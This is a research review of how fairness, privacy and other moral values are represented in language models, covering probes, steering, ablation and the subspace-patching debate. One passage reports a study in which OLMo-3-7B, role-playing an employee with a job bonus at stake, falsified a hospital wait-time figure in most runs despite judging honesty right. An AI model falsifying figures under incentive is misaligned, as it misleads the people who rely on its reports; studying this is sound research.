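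The two results below, for fairness and privacy, are invented. The numbers are AUROCs for distinguishing texts that uphold a value from texts that violate it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe | Case A: fairness pairs | Case A: privacy pairs | Case B: fairness pairs | Case B: privacy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Privacy | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A study that reported only the diagonal would give 0.90 and 0.88 in both cases. In case A, the diagonal average exceeds the average of the other two cells by 0.33, so the probes are fairly specific. In case B, the gap is 0.035. A probe trained only on privacy examples scores 0.86 on the fairness pairs in case B, so most of the fairness probe's success doesn't depend on anything particular to fairness. Comparing scores down a column is safer than comparing them along a row, because the test texts are the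 same throughout a column, and differences along a row also depend on how hard each value's texts are.

Case A could still be misleading if the fairness pairs are all about offices and the privacy pairs are all about clinics, because a probe for wrongdoing in offices would produce the same result. The fairness probe therefore also needs a test on unfair treatment in clinics. A score far below 0.5 on privacy pairs isn't evidence of specificity either. A fairness probe that scored 0.15 would rank most privacy violations above the acceptable cases, perhaps because it had learned that sharing things is fair.

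### Ten values in six models

*BACH-V* builds a ten-by-ten table for patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Equality is the closest to fairness, and privacy isn't on the list. The study covers six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The probes work like this:

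1. GPT-4o writes 400 sentences about a value and 400 unrelated ones, such as a sentence about children playing in a park.
2. The model under study explains each sentence in up to 80 words.
3. GPT-4o scores every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value.
4. At each layer, a linear probe learns to predict these scores from the MLP output. It minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty on its weights, and it replaces negative predictions with zero.
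5. The researchers keep the layer where the predictions correlate best with the scores on held-out explanations. To score a whole text, they average the probe's output over its tokens.

The L1 penalty doesn't make these probes sparse in a useful sense, because an MLP's output is in the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates, which don't correspond to individual neurons.

The researchers trained the probes only on explanations of abstract statements, then tested them on held-out explanations, descriptions of concrete events, and the models' own analyses of stories in which somebody has to choose. For each value, they subtracted the highest mismatched score from the matched score and divided the result by the matched score. This measure is stricter than a comparison with the average mismatched score, but it was still significantly positive in all six models on all three kinds of text. The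 probes' scores on the events also agreed well with relevance ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This is good evidence against a single general detector, which would give all ten values similar scores. It's weaker evidence that the probes detect values rather than topics. Texts about patriotism tend to mention nations and texts about rest tiredness, so topic alone could produce a strong diagonal. The prompt for the positive sentences also required each one to include the value's name. In a printed scoring example, GPT-4o gives "patriotism" a 6 and "loyalty" a 3, the same score as "this".

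The event texts also sometimes name the value. One courage story describes a scientist whose work is sustained "not by courage" but by her ego. Because the labels record only whether a text is relevant to a value, a perfect equality probe would give equal and unequal treatment the same score. A table of upheld and violated cases for fairness and privacy would be a harder test, but these probes were not built for it.

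### Why steering changed some answers and not others

In the same study, the researchers also used the probe weights to steer the model. They asked it whether a text about a concrete event was related to the value, or, for decisions, which of two actions to choose. Steering along the probe's direction made the model more likely to answer "related" or choose the action that matched the value, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. In one story, a housing complex bans all pets, so a resident with a certified therapy dog gets the same treatment as someone who wants an iguana. Qwen3-8B normally answered that this was related to equality, but it answered "No" when steered away from equality.

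Steering had no visible effect on the abstract explanations. *BACH-V* suggests that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model, or that they are in regions of the activation space where a small shift does nothing.

Differences in the model's starting confidence could explain this result more simply. The researchers removed events on which the model was already confident, but the abstract explanations were mostly clear cases. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "related", a probability of 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent, while one of 99.3 per cent rises only to 99.8. The same steering would therefore appear to have a strong effect on the events and almost none on the explanations, even if the model represented both in the same way. Measuring the change in log-odds, or applying the same filter to both sets, would test this.

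The answer the model is about to give is a confound here too. For the decisions, the story-writing prompt assigned the action that reflects the value to option A, and the results show how often the model chose A. Unless the researchers swapped the options, a direction that only favoured "A" would look like a direction for the value. A useful control would be to steer with the curiosity direction and ask about equality, since a push towards "Yes" or "A" would affect answers about both values.

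### Varying the framing and the verdict separately

If a dataset varies two properties independently, a probe for one can't succeed by detecting the other. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) independently varies the framing and the correct verdict for moral questions in general. Each question asks whether an action is acceptable, either given a rule or considering its outcomes, and the correct verdict is "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The training set has 180 examples of each of the four combinations.

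Shi trained one logistic probe for the framing and another for the verdict, using the last token's activations in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At layer 10 of Qwen, the framing probe's direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. The verdict probe's direction had a correlation of 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. The other two models gave similar results.

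So approval and framing don't have to share an axis, and a fairness study could use the same design by crossing the value at stake (fairness or privacy) with whether someone upholds it. But the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because framing and verdict are uncorrelated in the data by design. Two probes that predict them well will therefore tend to have uncorrelated outputs, even if one of them only counts the word "rule".

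Shi tested that possibility. On 32 newly written items, the framing probe was right 19 times, about one standard deviation better than guessing, while a hand-written keyword detector was right 24 times. The probe's accuracy was also only 52 per cent on a held-out source in which both framings begin with the same words, compared with at least 90 per cent on the three other sources. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, not that they have internalised a style of moral reasoning.

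The steering results complicate the separation further. Steering with the framing direction changed the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.7 on average, against 0.6 and 0.8 for two random directions. A direction can therefore carry almost no information about the verdict and still affect it. Shi argues that this isn't a general push towards acceptance, because steering corrected three of ten rule-framed questions and changed no answers to ten outcome-framed ones. But the outcome-framed questions also moved towards "acceptable", by 2.6, and the model may simply have been too confident for its answers to flip. (Removing the two directions at layer 10 had almost no selective effect.)

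### How much six moral directions share

Another way to assess specificity is to measure the angles between probes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained separate probes for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity on three base models, OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The training data for each probe was 32 pairs of sentences, each pairing a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar topic, length and structure.

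The probes were all close to perfect on small test sets. At layer 7 of the 1B model, the average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.26, and the fairness direction's similarity to the other five ranged from 0.20 to 0.29. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with collapse, where all six would point the same way, and isolation, where they would be perpendicular. If each direction consists of a common part and a part of its own, a cosine of 0.26 means the common part accounts for 26 per cent of its squared length.

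The study also measures how much of this could come from the method:

| Six probes | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own matched neutral texts | 0.01 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own matched neutral texts | 0.24 |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral texts | 0.53 |

These are averages over resampled training pairs, which is why the moral figure is 0.24 instead of 0.26. The last row matters for studies that compare values. If a researcher contrasts fairness and privacy texts with the same pool of neutral sentences, the two directions will look related because of the shared pool.

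The first row is a weaker control than it appears, because its six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have little reason to resemble one another. The moral sentences are probably all more emotionally charged than their neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common part may therefore be emotional rather than moral, and proposes testing this with a set of emotional but non-moral concepts, but did not run that control.

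A cosine of 0.26 also allows more confusion between values than one might expect. In the previous section's example, the fair and unfair texts had averages 8 standard deviations apart, with equal scatter in every direction. Along a probe direction with a cosine of 0.26 to that difference, the averages would still be 2.1 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.93. If the averages were only 3 standard deviations apart, the probe's AUROC would be 0.71, compared with 0.98 for the ideal fairness probe. Directions that look well separated can therefore fail the cross-value test, so measuring their angles can't replace it.

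A probe's direction may depend more on the example texts than on the value they illustrate. Reblitz-Richardson made a second set of directions for the 7B model from 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation, using differences in means. The original and new fairness directions had a cosine of only 0.14, and the highest such cosine for any foundation was 0.21. Within the original dataset, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. These figures aren't fully comparable, because five vignettes give a noisy average and a common neutral baseline raises the similarity within each dataset. Even so, it's hard to call either result "the fairness direction" when changing the texts alters it this much.

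For each of 15 kinds of conflict between values, such as care against authority, Reblitz-Richardson also trained a probe to tell dilemmas from neutral texts. On average, 12 per cent of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by its two foundations' directions, compared with 4 per cent for planes of unrelated foundations. So the model reuses some of the same directions when values conflict. Much of the rest of each dilemma's direction may reflect a difference in format, since the dilemmas are brief stories and the original sentences are plain statements.

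### Weights that matter for both fairness and privacy

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, studied fairness and privacy together. Their starting point was behavioural: training a model to handle privacy requests better could make it worse at fairness. They measure "awareness" as the percentage of requests that a model handles properly, for example by refusing to reveal a social security number or by avoiding discriminatory content. Their method, SPIN, looks for parts of the model that are important for both and switches them off:

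1. For each weight W in the model's matrices, compute |W × gradient of the loss| on question–answer examples about fairness, and average over the examples. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
2. Do the same with examples about privacy.
3. Take the highest-scoring weights from each list and keep those that are on both.
4. Drop any that also matter for general abilities, and set the rest to zero.

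Qian and colleagues call these units "coupled neurons", but each one is a single entry of a weight matrix, much smaller than an MLP neuron. The table gives fairness awareness and then privacy awareness, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 66.8 / 74.1 | 54.2 / 79.0 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.3 / 66.4 | 55.7 / 77.9 | 63.4 / 71.5 |
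| Vicuna-7B | 55.0 / 37.6 | 40.5 / 53.0 | 57.8 / 44.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 73.9 / 75.0 | 54.8 / 67.6 | 77.5 / 84.3 |

Three of the four models show the trade-off after fine-tuning. The fourth, Llama-2, got worse on both scores, which looks more like general damage. SPIN improved both scores in every model, although fine-tuning improved privacy more than SPIN did in Mistral and Vicuna.

Qian and colleagues attribute the trade-off to superposition, with fine-tuning pulling the same weights in two directions. They also found that SPIN reduced the statistical dependence between final-layer activations on fairness and privacy questions. This fits their explanation, but the selected weights needn't represent either value. A weight that affects how the model refuses requests would be important for both sets of examples. The score also uses an absolute value, so it can't distinguish weights that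 help the model give the right answer from weights that hinder it. If zeroing a weight improves both behaviours, the weight may have been hindering both. Running the same procedure on fairness and unrelated requests would show whether the overlap has anything to do with privacy.

### Schwartz's circle

If values really are related, a complete lack of overlap would be the wrong target, and a theory of how they relate could supply a better one. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* uses a version with 20 values. One of them, a concern for equality and justice, is close to fairness, but none is privacy. With 20 evenly spaced values, each step is 18 degrees, and the theory's predicted similarity is

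T = cos(18° × number of steps between the two values)

Neighbours have a prediction of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposites −1. The study computes a direction for each value, subtracts the average of all 20 directions, and correlates the remaining cosine similarities with T. These are the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, along with how much steering raised the choice of the target value's answer in the base model:

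| Directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Steering gain, base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Based on sparse autoencoder latents | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Trained by gradient descent to change the answer | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |

The directions that gradient descent found steer almost as well as the others but show no significant resemblance to the circle. An intervention can therefore work without reflecting how the values relate to each other, which is another reason not to treat successful steering as proof that a direction represents a value.

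For the other methods, the resemblance is real but moderate. The reported p-value for the correlation of 0.51 is below 10⁻¹³, but that calculation treats 190 pairs of values as independent when they come from only 20 directions. Shuffling the 20 value names and recomputing the correlation would be a fairer test. Some neighbours on the circle are facets of one value, such as personal and societal security, so part of the correlation may come from near-synonyms.

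Word use is a serious alternative explanation. Almost all the examples come from a collection of arguments that can each have several value labels. If people often label the same arguments with both achievement and power, the two directions will be similar because they share data. The researchers tested this with a subset that favours arguments with a single label. The correlations fell but remained significant for the main methods. They also persisted when the researchers paraphrased every question and answer, so they don't depend on exact wording. But paraphrasing doesn't change the subject of the debate, and compatible values may just come up in the same debates. A similarity matrix made from word counts alone would show how much of the circle is already in the texts.

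Even a perfect circle would not show whether the probes share a general sense of good and bad. Subtracting the average direction removes the part that all 20 probes have in common, so the comparison with T would look the same whether that part was large or absent.

Evidence is mixed on whether value directions group as moral foundations theory predicts. *Steering Geometry* finds that directions within one of the theory's two broad families are slightly more alike than directions from different families, by about 0.10 in cosine for the difference in means. Reblitz-Richardson finds no such grouping, but there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so that test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10. The two studies also define fairness differently. *Steering Geometry* uses a newer version of the theory, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality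 (rewarding people according to what they contribute) and puts them in different families. A probe for "fairness" may therefore mix two concepts.

### Contamination or a real relation

A fairness probe may respond to privacy violations because its training examples differed in general wrongness, tone or harm, and it learned that difference instead of fairness. This probably explains the nearly identical directions in Mittal and colleagues' first set of workplace values. But the response may also be correct. A clinic that passes a patient's record to his employer also treats him unfairly, and a probe that didn't respond to this would miss part of the concept of fairness.

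Cases in which the values come apart can help to decide:

| Case | Ranking | Applicants' medical records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By test score | Kept confidential |
| 2 | By surname | Kept confidential |
| 3 | By test score | Posted online for every applicant |
| 4 | By surname | Posted online for every applicant |

A probe that tracks only the fairness of the ranking would give cases 1 and 3 the same score. If a probe scores case 3 much lower, contamination is one explanation, but some people would say that posting the records was also unfair to the applicants. The probe's scores should therefore be compared with human ratings of fairness for all four cases. If people rate case 3 as slightly less fair than case 1, but the probe scores it as low as case 2, the probe is picking up something besides fairness.

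A researcher can also learn a general direction for wrongdoing from other cases, such as cruelty and broken promises, remove it from the activations, and retrain the fairness probe. If the probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.52, a linear probe can find almost nothing specific to fairness at that site. If it falls only to 0.85, the site has a fairness signal separate from the general direction. An intermediate result is harder to interpret because wrongness is part of unfairness, so removing the general direction may also remove part of the fairness concept.

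## Whether the model uses what the probe reads, before and after instruction tuning

Even if a site contains a fairness signal separate from a general signal for wrongness, the model's verdict on the manager may not depend on it. For example, an MLP at layer 8 could write the signal into the residual stream without any later component reading it. To test whether the verdict depends on the signal, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

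### Ablation, patching and steering

Let P be the projection onto a learned fairness subspace. Ablation removes whatever the activation h has in that subspace:

h′ = h − Ph

Zero may be an unusual value in the subspace, so researchers often use mean ablation, which replaces the component in the subspace with its average over many texts: h′ = h − Ph + Ph̄. If the verdict changes, it depended on something in the subspace. If it doesn't, the model may still use the information, because a later attention head can copy the same information from another token. Ma and colleagues used a form of ablation when they masked value heads.

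Activation patching, which distributed alignment search also uses, replaces the contents of the subspace with those from a run on another text. Researchers can patch a whole site in the same way. A common measure of success is the recovery score:

R = (patched output − target output) / (source output − target output)

Suppose the model's margin for "fair" over "unfair" is −3 on the surname story and +5 on the test-score story. If patching from the test-score story raises the surname story's margin to +1, R is 4/8 = 0.5. The site therefore carries enough information to move the output halfway. But patching the whole site transfers everything there that differs between the two runs, which may include tone or the word the model is about to write.

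Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αu

Steering shows that pushing the activation along u can change the output. This is the weakest evidence about how the model normally works, because α can be much larger than any natural difference. If fair and unfair stories are 2 apart along u, steering with α = 20 moves the activation ten times that distance.

A site with three coordinates shows how the methods can disagree. Let x be 1 for a fair story and −1 for an unfair one. The activation is (x, 0, x), and the rest of the model computes

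verdict = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first coordinate predicts fairness perfectly, but ablating it doesn't change the verdict, because the model gives it no weight. The second coordinate is zero on every real story, so no probe can learn anything from it, but steering along it changes the verdict. Only the third coordinate both varies with fairness and affects the verdict.

### The subspace-patching illusion

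Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use this network to show that patching can succeed for the wrong reason. Take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the unused coordinate with the one that is always zero. Now patch along v from the unfair activation (−1, 0, −1) into the fair one (1, 0, 1):

1. The source minus the target is (−2, 0, −2).
2. The part of that difference along v is (−1, −1, 0).
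3. Adding it to the target gives (0, −1, 1).
4. The verdict is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, or "unfair".

Patching the third coordinate would have given the same verdict, but this patch left it unchanged and used the difference in the first coordinate to activate the second. Zero ablation can mislead in the same way, since removing v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which lowers the verdict to 0.

A researcher can catch the problem here by patching the first two coordinates together, which gives (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the verdict at 1. Comparing (0, −1, 1) with real activations would also help, because no real story has a non-zero second coordinate. A larger subspace isn't a safeguard in itself because, as Makelov and colleagues explain, adding directions that hardly vary with the feature produces the same illusion at a higher rank.

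GPT-2 showed a similar effect on sentences such as "Lisa and Max went to the park and Max gave a flower to", which should end with "Lisa". Researchers patched one MLP's activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. Patching all its neurons raised the margin for the right name by about 0.4, but patching a single learned direction lowered it by about 1.3.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them developed distributed alignment search, the method Makelov et al. criticize. They argue that a network can implement the same function in more than one way, just as x − x + x copies x twice, so finding an unexpected direction reveals something about the network's geometry.

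They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. The test splits a direction into the part that the next weights read and the part that they don't, then patches only the first part. If the effect mostly disappears, the direction counts as illusory. For the third coordinate, which is the correct direction, the part that the weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching it preserves only 20 per cent of the effect.

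That figure depends on using (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. When the vector is rescaled to that length, the patch has its full effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the direction look more illusory, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. After rescaling, the misleading direction v also passes, because the part of it that the weights read points the same way. In this example, neither version of the test separates the right direction from the wrong one.

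Their objection to the evidence from real models is stronger. In the experiment with names, patching the learned MLP directions produced the intended answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-2 gets the task right 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had measured changes in the margin, which can be large without changing the answer.

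Some of the disagreement is about whether the goal is to explain the model's verdicts or to control them. A pathway that is inactive on every ordinary story can't explain the model's verdicts on such stories, but it may still work well for controlling those verdicts.

### Moral framing in Gemma before and after tuning

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous submission to an ICML workshop, uses all these ideas to compare the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B. It studies moral framing (whether a text presents an act sympathetically or critically) rather than fairness or privacy.

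The researchers took 50 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version describes his loyalty, while the condemning version describes a man who couldn't understand what the others were asking of him.

The model then had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the actions were justified. The researchers measured the difference between the two answers' logits, which are the scores the model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. The shift is this difference for the sympathetic version minus the difference for the condemning one.

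| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on framing, best layer | 0.92 (layer 25) | 0.97 (layer 14) |
| Average shift, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Highest cosine between framing and answer directions | 0.05 (layer 14) | 0.31 (layer 25) |

The researchers kept all versions of a dilemma in the same set when they split the data. A probe detected the framing with at least 85 per cent accuracy at every layer, both before and after instruction tuning, but only the tuned model's answers depended on the framing. A shift of 12.18 in log-odds multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 195,000.

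The last row gives the cosine between two directions. The framing direction is the difference in means between sympathetic and condemning texts. The answer direction is the output matrix's vector for "Yes" minus its vector for "No". At layer 25, the cosine was 0.04 in the pretrained model and 0.31 in the tuned model, 8.4 times as large. The ratio is less informative than the tuned value because the pretrained value is close to chance. Two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

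The researchers ran their interventions only on the tuned model. First they patched the last token's activations at layer 20, using the 83 dilemmas where the two framings gave answers at least 2 logits apart:

| Site at layer 20 | Recovery, condemning into sympathetic | Recovery, sympathetic into condemning |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | 0.885 | 0.521 |
| Residual stream after the layer | 0.918 | 0.565 |
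| Attention output | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| MLP output | 0.223 | 0.026 |

By layer 20, then, the last token's residual stream already contained most of the information that separated the answers, and the layer itself added little. Patches towards condemnation probably work better because the model condemns by default. Its average margin was −12 for condemning texts, −8 for abstract ones and about 0 for sympathetic ones.

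The second intervention is closer to a test of the framing itself. The researchers found the four main directions of the differences between framings and removed them. They compared the result with removing the answer direction, removing the part of the framing subspace perpendicular to the answer direction, and removing 20 random rank-4 subspaces. The numbers are the fraction by which the shift shrank:

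| What they removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer direction (rank 1) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Framing subspace (rank 4) | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Framing subspace, perpendicular part | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Best of 20 random subspaces | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

At layer 20, most of the effect depends on directions perpendicular to the answer direction. By layer 28, more of it depends on the answer direction. We would expect this shift if the later layers turn the framing into an answer. The subspace at layer 20 is therefore unlikely to contain only the word "Yes" or "No".

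The random subspaces are a fairly easy baseline to beat, even though the researchers matched their norms. The framing subspace comes from differences between the same 100 text pairs used in the test, so removing it makes each pair's activations more alike, whatever those differences represent. They may include the narrator's voice or emotional language. Learning the subspace from half the dilemmas and testing it on the other half would provide better evidence.

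The researchers also looked for attention heads that write along the answer direction. Mean-ablating the ten strongest, mostly in layers 23 and 24, cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04. Removing ten random heads with the same spread over layers left it at 12.41 on average.

Emotional tone alone doesn't seem to explain the result. For 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of things like food and weather, the cosine with the answer direction at layer 25 was only 0.02. The connection was less specific on the output side, where the framing direction also lined up with "True" over "False" and "good" over "bad", though not with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". So the tuned model seems to connect moral framing to approval in general.

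### What the pretrained model's silence means

The main evidence for the title's claim that the pretrained model doesn't use the framing is that model's answers, since the researchers did not patch or ablate it. A pretrained model continues text and may not treat the prompt as a question that needs a "Yes" or a "No". Judging by the width of the intervals, the shifts for single dilemmas had a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits before tuning and about 14 after it. The pretrained model's answers hardly moved for any pair of texts, which suggests they may not have depended much on the stories.

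A positive control would help, such as a factual question whose answer differs between two versions of a story. If the pretrained model answered correctly for both versions and still ignored the framing, the claim would be much stronger. Worked examples in the prompt could also show the pretrained model what kind of answer to give.

Another limit is that both sources are popular fiction, and the models' training data probably includes many arguments about these scenes. Replacing the names in 40 dilemmas reduced the shift from 8.96 to 6.19, so recognition of the scenes may explain some of the shift. The researchers found a positive shift in nine other tuned models, from 3.60 logits in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen2.5-32B, but they compared only Gemma-3-4B with its pretrained version.

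### Equal protection and privacy in court cases

An informal study on an online forum reached a different result for pretrained models, using labels closer to fairness and privacy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 landmark US Supreme Court opinions from 0 to 1 on how much each of five principles drove the decision: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Pairs of pretrained and tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then received the facts of each case and a request for a ruling. Ridge regression predicted the five scores from the last token's activations.

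The author repeated the regression with the scores shuffled between cases. In every family except Qwen2.5-32B, the tuned model's real scores beat more than 99 per cent of the shuffles. The pretrained models' real scores didn't consistently beat their shuffles, which suggests that tuning made the principles readable.

With 49 cases and thousands of coordinates, a regression can easily miss information that is present in the activations. The choice of token may matter too. A tuned model is about to write a ruling at the last token, so the relevant principles may be represented there, while a pretrained model may carry the same information at earlier tokens. Running the probe at other positions could test this. The labels also measure how much a principle mattered, so privacy can score high in a case where the court discussed it at length and then ruled against it. In constitutional law, privacy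 often concerns freedom from government interference in personal decisions, such as whether to have an abortion, and has little to do with a clinic sending records to an employer.

Interventions were much less successful than the regressions. Patching activations from a tuned model into its pretrained version restored the expected legal principles only in Gemma-2-27B. In the same model, steering towards a principle added it to 11 of 25 opinions but lowered its rank in 4. Steering away removed it from 5 and made it more prominent in 7. The forum post reports no steering with random directions, so it's hard to tell how many of these changes would have followed from any disturbance of the same size.

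### Information used for one output but not another

A model may use a feature for one kind of output and not for another. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tests this with moral judgment and refusal in OLMo-3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2. The study used 42 pairs of similar requests that the model judges in opposite ways. It patched between the two requests of each pair, at first in full and then only within the main directions of the model's moral representation. The table shows what fraction of the full patch's effect remained, measured along one direction for judgment and another for refusal:

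| Number of moral directions patched | Judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Patching more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Patching a single direction for harm had an effect of 0.33 on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on harm and not on most of the moral content that judgment uses. The evidence is only suggestive, because a bootstrap interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). The pattern disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B, where the effects were 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgment.

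A fairness subspace that affects what a model says about a hiring decision may still have no effect on whether the model helps someone discriminate, so each type of output needs its own test.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's judgments with its actions, using only behavioural evidence. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for her job. The model decides what Dana should do in one call, and in another it is told that it is Dana. OLMo-3-7B judged that she should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

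In 19 per cent of 136 scenarios, chosen because the model's own actions made them informative, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the incentive from the same scenarios, the figure was 10 per cent. Some of that 10 per cent comes from the design, since the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately. On a more sensitive measure, the incentive raised the probability the model gave to the wrong option by 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.1 to 8.6).

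One set of scenarios, about fairness, offered a choice between favouring one's own group and treating everyone equally. By the probability measure, the incentive's effect there was 12 points (5 to 20), the largest of the four main sets. But there were only about two dozen of these scenarios, and the results depended on whether Claude or GPT wrote them. The model's usual action contradicted its judgment in none of the 11 written by Claude and in 5 of the 13 written by GPT.

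The gap between acting and judging also depended on how developers tuned the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained weights. Across 586 scenarios, the incentive widened the gap by 2.8 points in Meta's model and 0.1 in Tulu 3. Both models responded strongly when a system prompt ordered the wrong action, so the test could detect a gap in either.

Because the study doesn't examine activations, it can't show whether the two tuning methods connected the same features differently. It does show that a probe that accurately predicts a model's moral judgments may predict its actions poorly. The same problem seems to arise with privacy. Reblitz-Richardson cites a 2024 study by Shao and colleagues in which models answered questions about privacy norms better than they followed those norms when acting as agents.

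A difference between pretrained and tuned models can come from the format of the prompt, since pretrained models have no chat format. When Reblitz-Richardson presented the scenarios to the tuned OLMo-3 as plain text, the gap without any incentive was −0.038, compared with +0.055 in the model's usual chat format.

### Where tuning acts, and where interventions work

Some researchers argue that most of tuning's effect comes from a few middle layers. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of the 16 layers, Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the pretrained model and measured how much more probable the preferred answer became relative to the rejected one. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

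Chaudhury then used a regression with an L1 penalty to predict the effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero weight, which was −0.18, so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that tuning improves answers by changing layer 8. Neighbouring layers also tend to change together, so the selection of layer 8 over its neighbours may be largely arbitrary.

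At layer 9, patching only the top four components of the tuned activations gave an effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full patch. Chaudhury takes this as evidence that the preference signal is low-rank. But the similarity is surprising, because four dimensions out of 2,048 can't preserve much of what distinguishes one token from another. Both patches may have disrupted the pretrained model's predictions in a similar way, and the measure may partly reflect that disruption.

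The ten heads in Gemma are better evidence for localisation because removing random heads had almost no effect. Refusal in OLMo-3 was more spread out. The ten most important heads accounted for 45 per cent of the effect that Reblitz-Richardson attributed to heads, and it took 67 to reach 80 per cent.

Even when a feature is easy to locate with a probe, the best layer for reading it may be a poor place to intervene. In the tuned Gemma, probe accuracy peaked at layer 14, but the framing direction had almost no component along the answer direction until layer 23. Another informal forum post reports a clearer mismatch in OLMo-3-32B, a pretrained model with 64 layers. Its author trained probes on 135 contrast pairs covering 15 themes, among them fairness and privacy, to find one general direction for "pro-human values". The five layers tested all separated held-out examples perfectly, but steering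 worked at only some of them:

| Layer | Held-out separation | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.00 | Worked cleanly |
| 32 | 1.00 | Worked at moderate strength, unstable at high strength |
| 40 | 1.00 | Almost none |
| 48 | 1.00 | Almost none |

The post gives no separate steering result for layer 16. The last column is provisional because the author had not finished collecting human ratings of the steered texts. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a probe can read information passed on to the late layers, but few layers remain after them to use a change. Perfect scores also provide no basis for choosing between layers. A fairness study should therefore choose its intervention layer by the size of the effect on validation stories.

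The choice of layer can even change what a failed intervention means. Reblitz-Richardson found that patching away harmful content reduced refusal in Llama-3.1-8B at some earlier layers but had no consistent effect at layer 16. The model may already have settled on refusing by then. A researcher who had tried only layer 16 might have concluded that refusal didn't depend on that content. (*BACH-V*'s steering, which changed answers about events but not abstract explanations, shows that the choice of task matters too.)

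### New features or new connections

Instruction tuning could create value-related features, or it could connect existing features to the model's answers. If tuning creates the features, probes should fail on the pretrained model. If it connects existing ones, probes should succeed before and after tuning, but intervening on the features should change the answers mainly in the tuned model.

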